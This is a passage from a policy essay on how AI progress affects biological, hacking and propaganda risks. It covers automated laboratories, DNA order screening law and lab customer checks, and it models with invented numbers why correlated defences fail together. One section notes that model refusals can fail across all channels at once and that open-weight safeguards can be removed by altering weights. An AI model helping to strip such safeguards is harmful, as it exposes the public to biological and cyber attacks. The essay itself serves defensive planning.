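Slow progress in general-purpose robots is therefore weaker protection than it seems. It would keep an untrained person from setting up a robot at home that could do whatever a biologist could do, but not from using a laboratory that somebody else had built.

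### When biological risk would follow AI capability closely

Automation would couple biological risk closely to general capability if four conditions held together:

1. Machines can handle varied laboratory work.
2. AI can direct the machines without expert help.
3. Unauthorised people can use them.
4. Nobody checks what users order.

The first condition is only partly met. AutoDNA worked across four applications and more than 20 types of instrument, a far wider range than that of the single-purpose machines Ginkgo describes, but it did not work with living cells. The robot that did work with cells performed one family of procedures, much less productively than people. None of these demonstrations shows a machine doing the full range of work that a difficult biological project would need.

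The second condition holds inside some laboratories after experts have built them. Turner points out that AutoDNA still relies on human expertise even when the person requesting an experiment has none. The builders put their tacit knowledge into the instruments and software once, and every later user benefits from it without learning it. Software can spread skill this way, unlike a chatbot that coaches one beginner at a time.

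It is unknown how much this would help a novice. Turner notes that the AutoDNA paper does not show that novices could do dangerous work or measure how much assistance they would get. Researchers could find out by repeating the Active Site trial with an automated laboratory instead of chatbots. Turner wants evaluations of this kind to test what people can achieve with the complete system, including whether its checks refuse the requests they should.

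The third condition mostly does not hold for the most capable systems. AutoDNA belongs to one university, OpenAI and Ginkgo ran their project jointly, and OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind only to organisations it considers eligible. Remote laboratories, however, exist to serve outside customers, so access depends on which customers they accept. Because these laboratories are connected to networks, keeping everyone else out also depends partly on computer security. Biological risk may therefore be linked to computer intrusion, the channel where AI skills have grown fastest.

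The fourth condition depends on each laboratory's rules. AutoDNA tests its instrument code in a simulation before running it, which can catch mistakes such as trying to measure a sample before it is in the machine. The simulation does not assess whether the experiment is a good idea. In a commentary that Turner quotes, James Zou draws this distinction between operational safety and biosecurity, and argues that laboratories should screen proposed experiments as they become more accessible.

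The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks, quoted in the same essay, questions whether AutoDNA gives people enough opportunity to follow what it is doing. Haibo Chen, one of its creators, replies that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosecurity plan, with points where a person must give permission and the ability to pause an experiment. Such a plan would matter much more if the university opened the laboratory to outsiders than it does while the users are the people who built it.

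Screening affects coupling as well as the level of risk, because an attacker whose order is refused has to do the work by hand. In the step model's illustrative numbers, an attacker with good digital help has a 0.0324 chance of success when two steps are manual. Suppose an automated laboratory would raise that to 0.1296. If screening stops 99% of dangerous orders, the chance of success by the automated route falls to 0.0013, and attackers do better by hand, where progress in AI helps less. If screening stops only half, the chance is 0.065, so attackers would choose the automated route and their chance of success would improve with each new model.

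As of December 2026, automation has weakened the protection from the first two conditions much more than the protection from the third. The remaining protection increasingly depends on who controls the machines, which a company or government could change in a week without any advance in AI.

### A few large laboratories or many small ones

Automation might make biological work easier to supervise. If robots are expensive and work best in large facilities, scientists may send their experiments to a few sites instead of doing them at thousands of separate benches. PNNL, for example, is developing autonomous laboratories on a large scale (PNNL, *Autonomy Accelerates Science on a National Scale*, 2026). A regulator could inspect a handful of such sites. Each site could also record every order and movement, whereas work done by hand is recorded only if the person doing it chooses to write it down.

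This would reverse part of the usual argument. Better AI would still make people more capable of planning an attack, but more of the physical work would happen in places where somebody could refuse to do it. If students also stopped practising manual skills, fewer people could do the work anywhere else.

Supervising some laboratories offers limited protection because an attacker could choose an unsupervised one. Concentrating work in large automated sites also makes mistakes more serious. A dishonest employee at an ordinary laboratory can misuse one bench, but a fault in the controls of a large automated site could give many people access to equipment and built-in expertise they could never have assembled themselves.

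Automation may also remove some informal supervision. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, describes a future university laboratory with a principal investigator, some trainees, and far less of today's hierarchy between them. One scientist it quotes compares this to self-driving cars and wants to "elevate humans to setting destinations". Fewer people at the bench means fewer colleagues who might ask what an unusual experiment is for, and good records can make up for that only if somebody reads them.

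The main reply to the concentration argument is that the equipment may become cheaper. Computers were once large shared machines in a few institutions, and now people carry them in their pockets. Laboratory robots might follow the same path, and software like AutoDNA's could help by letting a model coordinate many kinds of instrument through standard commands. A small laboratory might then automate one machine at a time.

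Spending on laboratory automation appears to be growing gradually. 范 cites an estimate by Grand View Research that the world spent $8.27 billion on it in 2024 and will spend $18.39 billion in 2033. At that rate, 9.3% a year, spending doubles in about eight years, far more slowly than AI skills do. But spending is a poor measure of how many people own a machine. If the price of a typical robot halved while spending doubled, companies would sell four times as many robots.

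Even cheap hardware spreads more slowly than software, because each robot has to be manufactured, shipped and sold, and the buyer needs supplies to keep it running. A downloadable AI model can reach a million computers in a day. Governments would therefore have more warning and more opportunities to intervene with laboratory robots than with hacking skills, although second-hand robot sales would be harder to track than new ones.

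The concentration argument and the reply could both be right at different times. Large supervised sites may dominate while the technology is new and needs engineers on hand, and small machines may catch up later. If so, the early years would be the easiest time to set rules for who may use automated laboratories, because there would be few owners to persuade.

### A delay instead of a barrier

General progress in AI may also speed up robotics. Models already write much of the software that robotics researchers need, and AI agents could help design parts, run simulations and analyse why a robot dropped something. Some robots use a general-purpose language model to turn requests into actions, so they improve without new machinery when the model gets better at this.

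Suppose, with invented numbers, that machines' physical skills double every 20 months for three years, and that AI-assisted research then shortens the doubling time to five months. The machines would improve about 3.5-fold in the first three years and another 28-fold in the next two, or nearly 100-fold in total. Without the acceleration, they would improve eightfold in five years. Most of the improvement would come in the last two years, after three years in which AI seemed to have little effect on physical work.

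Robotics research also has physical steps, which could limit this acceleration. A simulation can test many ways to grip a tube, but its results are only as accurate as its model of friction, wear and liquids that stick to the sides. Engineers also have to build prototypes and wait for parts. OpenAI's suggestions for improving the robot that produced a tenth of the human result included more precise liquid handling, better temperature control and closer imitation of how people handle cells. A better language model could help engineers with all of these, but they would still have to repair or replace an inaccurate pump.

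Laboratory automation may also advance without broader progress in robotics, because engineers can automate one procedure at a time with existing machines, and AI makes each new procedure quicker to set up. Coupling would then return unevenly, first for standard work with molecules, later for work with living cells, and perhaps last for the unfamiliar problems that now take a trained person years to learn to solve.

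The coupling of biological risk in the correlation formula, λ, is therefore not constant. In the invented example, physical skills respond to AI progress four times as strongly after the third year as before it. Biological risk and intrusion would diverge in the data from the first three years, and a government that used those data to plan for the next two years would be unprepared.

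## Choosing defences when threats rise at different rates

Even if a government expects intrusion to grow quickly and biological risk slowly, those growth rates alone don't justify spending most of its money on computer security, because they don't determine how much harm the next million pounds would prevent. Coupling is more useful for deciding what kind of defence to buy and how often to replace it.

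### Which defences keep their value

Companies that make synthetic DNA to order can compare each order with sequences linked to dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Suppose, for illustration, that this screening stops 90% of dangerous orders. In the step model, better AI raised the chance of success in the channel with two physical steps from 0.0081 to 0.0324. Screening would reduce that chance by 0.0073 before the improvement and by 0.0292 after it. If screening still stops 90% of dangerous orders after AI improves, it becomes four times as valuable.

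Defences against intrusion usually stop a smaller share of attacks over time. A fix closes one weakness, but attackers may find others with next year's model, so defenders have to keep looking for weaknesses with models about as good as the attackers'. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two defences cost the same and each prevents £10 million of harm in its first year. One loses half of its remaining effect each year and the other loses a tenth. If the threats stay the same, the first prevents £20 million of harm over its life and the second prevents £100 million.

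The comparison changes if the threats grow. If the harm at stake in the first channel doubled every year, the first defence would still prevent £10 million a year, for a total of £100 million after ten years, compared with £65 million for the second. A defender therefore needs to know how fast both attackers' skills and the harm from intrusion are growing, but there is much less public evidence on harm.

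Physical checks also have the advantage that a failed attempt can stop the attacker from trying again. If a network defence blocks 90% of intrusion attempts, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of getting through at least once, and software makes ten attempts easy. A refused DNA order can lead to a police report. If half of refusals led to a report that ended the attempt, a check that stops 90% of orders would give even someone who kept trying until caught only an 18% chance of success.

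A digital check can keep its value as models improve, but it has to require something that a better model doesn't supply. For example, when social media platforms require proof of identity to open an account, they limit influence operations in much the same way as a physical check does.

Physical checks still need upkeep. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that efforts to expand the lists used in screening could quickly fall behind. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) write that technical advances over the previous six months had already required changes to their strategy. They work at Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that supports DNA screening, and are optimistic about the updates under way, but they accept that screening could become less robust than they had hoped. If it does, the 90% in the example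 would fall over time, and the case for physical checks depends on it falling more slowly than the protection from digital checks.

### DNA order screening in law and practice

American companies have voluntarily screened nucleic acid orders for about two decades. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that private entities developed the first screening software in the mid-2000s. Voluntary federal guidance followed in 2010. Edward You, who represented the FBI in that work, recalls in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that officials asked what people were ordering and with what intent. The officials did much less about intent than about what was being ordered.

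On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a stricter policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main requirements. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The same buying rule covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. These machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under approved conditions.

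The policy also changes who judges whether screening works. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the 2024 federal framework relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will now write the standards, verify the screeners, and test both screeners and suppliers by posing as an adversary. The health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. A researcher can lose federal funding for up to five years over a violation, which can also count against the whole institution.

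The requirements take full effect in October 2027 and bind only people and organisations that take federal research money. NTI notes that suppliers may choose to screen everyone but don't have to. A future administration could also revise the policy. NIST's duties depend on funding, so a small cut there could weaken the system even though suppliers and universities pay most of its running costs.

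Congress could extend the rules to the whole market. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar have introduced a bill that would require every supplier selling to American customers to screen orders, with audits and adversarial testing, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. The House also has a bill, and neither had become law by mid-November, according to NTI. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

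Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have parallel screening initiatives. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American screening rules may spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to follow them to sell to American customers. That would work best under a law covering all sales, since a rule about federal grants gives foreign suppliers less reason to comply.

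### Checks on laboratory customers

Laboratories that run experiments for outside customers have no equivalent system. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* (August 2026) found that some remote laboratories take voluntary precautions, but that the United States has no uniform or mandatory rules for screening their customers or experiments. Federal biosafety requirements apply to these laboratories only if they receive federal funding. Contract research organisations, which carry out experiments for drug and biotechnology companies, did about $92 billion of business in 2025. Many already face heavy regulation in some areas, such as clinical trials.

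Export controls are a poor fit for remote laboratories because a customer can order work from a laboratory in another country without the equipment moving. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes these laboratories as a new business model that makes it challenging to apply such controls.

A laboratory has a harder judgement to make than a DNA company, because it must assess the purpose of an experiment as well as an ordered sequence. Checking the customer may be easier. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that content filters suit biological AI tools badly, because nobody can yet reliably predict what a biological design will do. It proposes three tiers of customer checks, modelled on banks' anti-money-laundering rules. A laboratory could apply the same principle. Turner adds that laboratories should record who authorised each piece of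 work, so that investigators can trace it if a check fails.

Additional funding may therefore achieve more if spent on laboratory checks than on DNA screening, which already has a federal policy, a testing agency and years of industry practice. Few outsiders can yet use the most capable automated laboratories, so the checks would bring little immediate benefit, but the case for setting rules early still applies. Monrad and colleagues have started a programme that covers automated laboratories, contract research and biological materials.

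### When every channel relies on refusals

AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, and many add separate programs that block dangerous conversations. One set of safeguards can cover intrusion, propaganda and biology, which keeps costs down, but one failure can then expose all three. If refusals were the only protection and failed in 20% of years, all three channels would be unprotected in those years. If each channel had its own defence that failed just as often, but independently of the others, all three would be unprotected at once in only 0.8% of years.

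If the model's refusals failed, the hacker, the propagandist and the person attempting a biological attack would all gain its help on the same day. Physical steps would still slow the biological attack. But if the government had counted refusals as a separate defence in each channel, it would have counted the same defence three times.

Users can remove safeguards from open-weight models without attacking an AI company, because anyone can download these models and alter their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The Belfer Center concludes that users can easily undo the safeguards on open biological models after release.

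AISI found that open models trailed closed ones in hacking skill by four to seven months, which gives a rough idea of how long refusals by closed models can protect against a new hacking ability. Defenders should use that time to prepare. No comparable figure exists for biological uplift. An executive order of June 2026 lets developers give the US government access to their most advanced models before release, but this review is voluntary and covers only cybersecurity risks, not biological ones.

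DNA order screening, vaccine stockpiles and monitoring for unusual outbreaks do not depend on whether an attacker's AI model refuses requests. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes nine measures that RAND proposed, which combine limits on access to dangerous information and materials with detection and deterrence. RAND treats epidemic readiness as part of deterrence because an attack is less attractive if it would achieve little.

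### What diversification gains and loses

How often two defences fail at once depends on the correlation between their failures. Suppose each fails in 20% of years. If the failures are independent, both defences fail in 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of years. If the failures have correlation ρ, the probability that both fail in a given year is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, where 0.16 is 0.2 × 0.8, the variance of each defence's yearly failure.

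| Correlation of failures | Both fail | Exactly one fails | Neither fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 32% | 64% |
| 0.4 | 10.4% | 19.2% | 70.4% |
| 0.8 | 16.8% | 6.4% | 76.8% |

How much correlated failure matters depends on whether the defences protect the same channel. If they are two layers in front of one target, an attack succeeds only when both fail. If each layer fails in 20% of years, both fail in 4% of years when their failures are independent, but in 16.8% when the correlation is 0.8. Two independent layers could each fail in up to 41% of years and still do as well as the correlated pair. A less reliable defence can therefore be worth buying if it fails for different reasons.

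If the defences protect separate channels, diversification leaves the average number of failures unchanged, at 0.4 a year in every row. Moving from a correlation of 0.8 to independent defences makes double failures rarer but raises the share of years with at least one failure from 23.2% to 36%. This reduces expected harm only if two failures at once cause more than twice the harm of one. They might, because the same officials, engineers and emergency budget would have to deal with both. If a double failure did four times the harm of a single one, the expected yearly harm would be 0.48 units with independent defences and 0.74 with a correlation of 0.8.

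The correlations of 0.4 and 0.8 were introduced as correlations between risks, but failures of the defences may be correlated to a different degree. Biological risk and intrusion could rise and fall largely separately, yet the defences against them could fail together if both depended on the same model's refusals. The two risks could also rise together while their defences, such as DNA screening and rapid software repair, seldom failed for the same reason. A government can do little about how AI progress links the risks, but it can choose defences with different weaknesses.

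Nobody has measured these failure correlations, but planners can still look for shared causes, such as dependence on one supplier, one database or one agency's budget. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats*, by Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, summarises a RAND workshop that took a similar approach, examining potential failure modes and what each measure depends on before assembling a portfolio.

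### A slow risk can still deserve the most money

Someone could accept all of this and still put biological defence first, because a single failure could kill millions. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, which summarises a RAND analysis, makes this case and adds that defenders' main advantage, better access to tools and knowledge, could shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper.

The invented example from the start supports the objection. One channel begins at 2,000 expected deaths a year and grows by 10% per model generation, while the other begins at 50 and doubles each generation. The second channel would not overtake the first until the seventh generation. In the first year, cutting the larger risk by 5% would prevent 100 expected deaths, twice as many as eliminating the smaller one. Weak coupling therefore doesn't justify a small budget for biological risk.

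Estimates of the risk, including Righetti's, are very uncertain, which is a reason to spend that budget on measures that would be worth having even if the true figure were near the bottom of the range. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for investment in AI-enabled disease surveillance, diagnostics and medical countermeasures. All three would also help in a natural epidemic, whereas screening DNA orders would not.

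### Starting before the evidence arrives

A physical barrier could also fall faster than a government can respond. The new DNA screening policy takes full effect in October 2027, 29 months after the executive order behind it. If hacking skill doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, it would double about six times in that period. Laboratory automation has not advanced at such a steady pace, but a company could open a capable automated laboratory to the public much faster than officials could write rules for it.

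Waiting for proof can therefore be expensive even when sudden change is unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defence costs £10 million a year to keep ready and would take two years to build from nothing. If the barrier fell without the defence in place, the country would lose £200 million in each of those two years, or £400 million in total. Keeping the defence ready for a year would then be worth the cost if the chance of the barrier falling that year was above 2.5%.

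The objection does not justify preparing fully for every imaginable change, because there are too many and precautions have drawbacks. Owens notes, for example, that restricting public data could slow research. Steph Guerra, who led RAND's work on the nine measures, told Owens that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology. It is better to start early on defences that take a long time to build but cost little to maintain, such as draft rules, trained inspectors and tested reporting channels. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) drew similar ideas from a series of crisis exercises about AI and viruses, which pointed to better biological surveillance, early warning and prepared playbooks.

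### Evidence that should move the money

The absence of attacks is weak evidence that the risk hasn't risen. If the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic were 0.15%, Righetti's baseline, a decade would pass without one 98.5% of the time. If AI had raised the chance to 1%, a decade would still pass without one 90% of the time, so a government needs evidence that changes sooner than the record of attacks does.

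| Observation | Change in spending |
|---|---|
| Beginners with new models do far better in a real laboratory than beginners without them | More for physical checks and epidemic response |
| A capable automated laboratory opens to outside customers | Customer and experiment checks there at once |
| Screeners do worse in NIST's tests | More for updating them, and for defences that do not rely on screening |
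| Congress extends DNA screening to every supplier | New money goes to laboratories and materials |
| An open model matches closed models that have biological safeguards | Stop counting refusals as a layer |
| Losses from intrusion rise, not just attempts | More for rapid repair and recovery |
| Repeated AI conversations change opinions lastingly | More for limiting covert accounts |

Each observation needs a threshold set before the result arrives, or officials can explain away whatever they see. DNA screening already has some thresholds. Monrad and colleagues want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of them to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. If suppliers approach both targets, extra money for screening will achieve less. If test results get worse despite regular updates, the money should go elsewhere. Monrad and colleagues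 say they are prepared to give lower priority to measures they have long championed.
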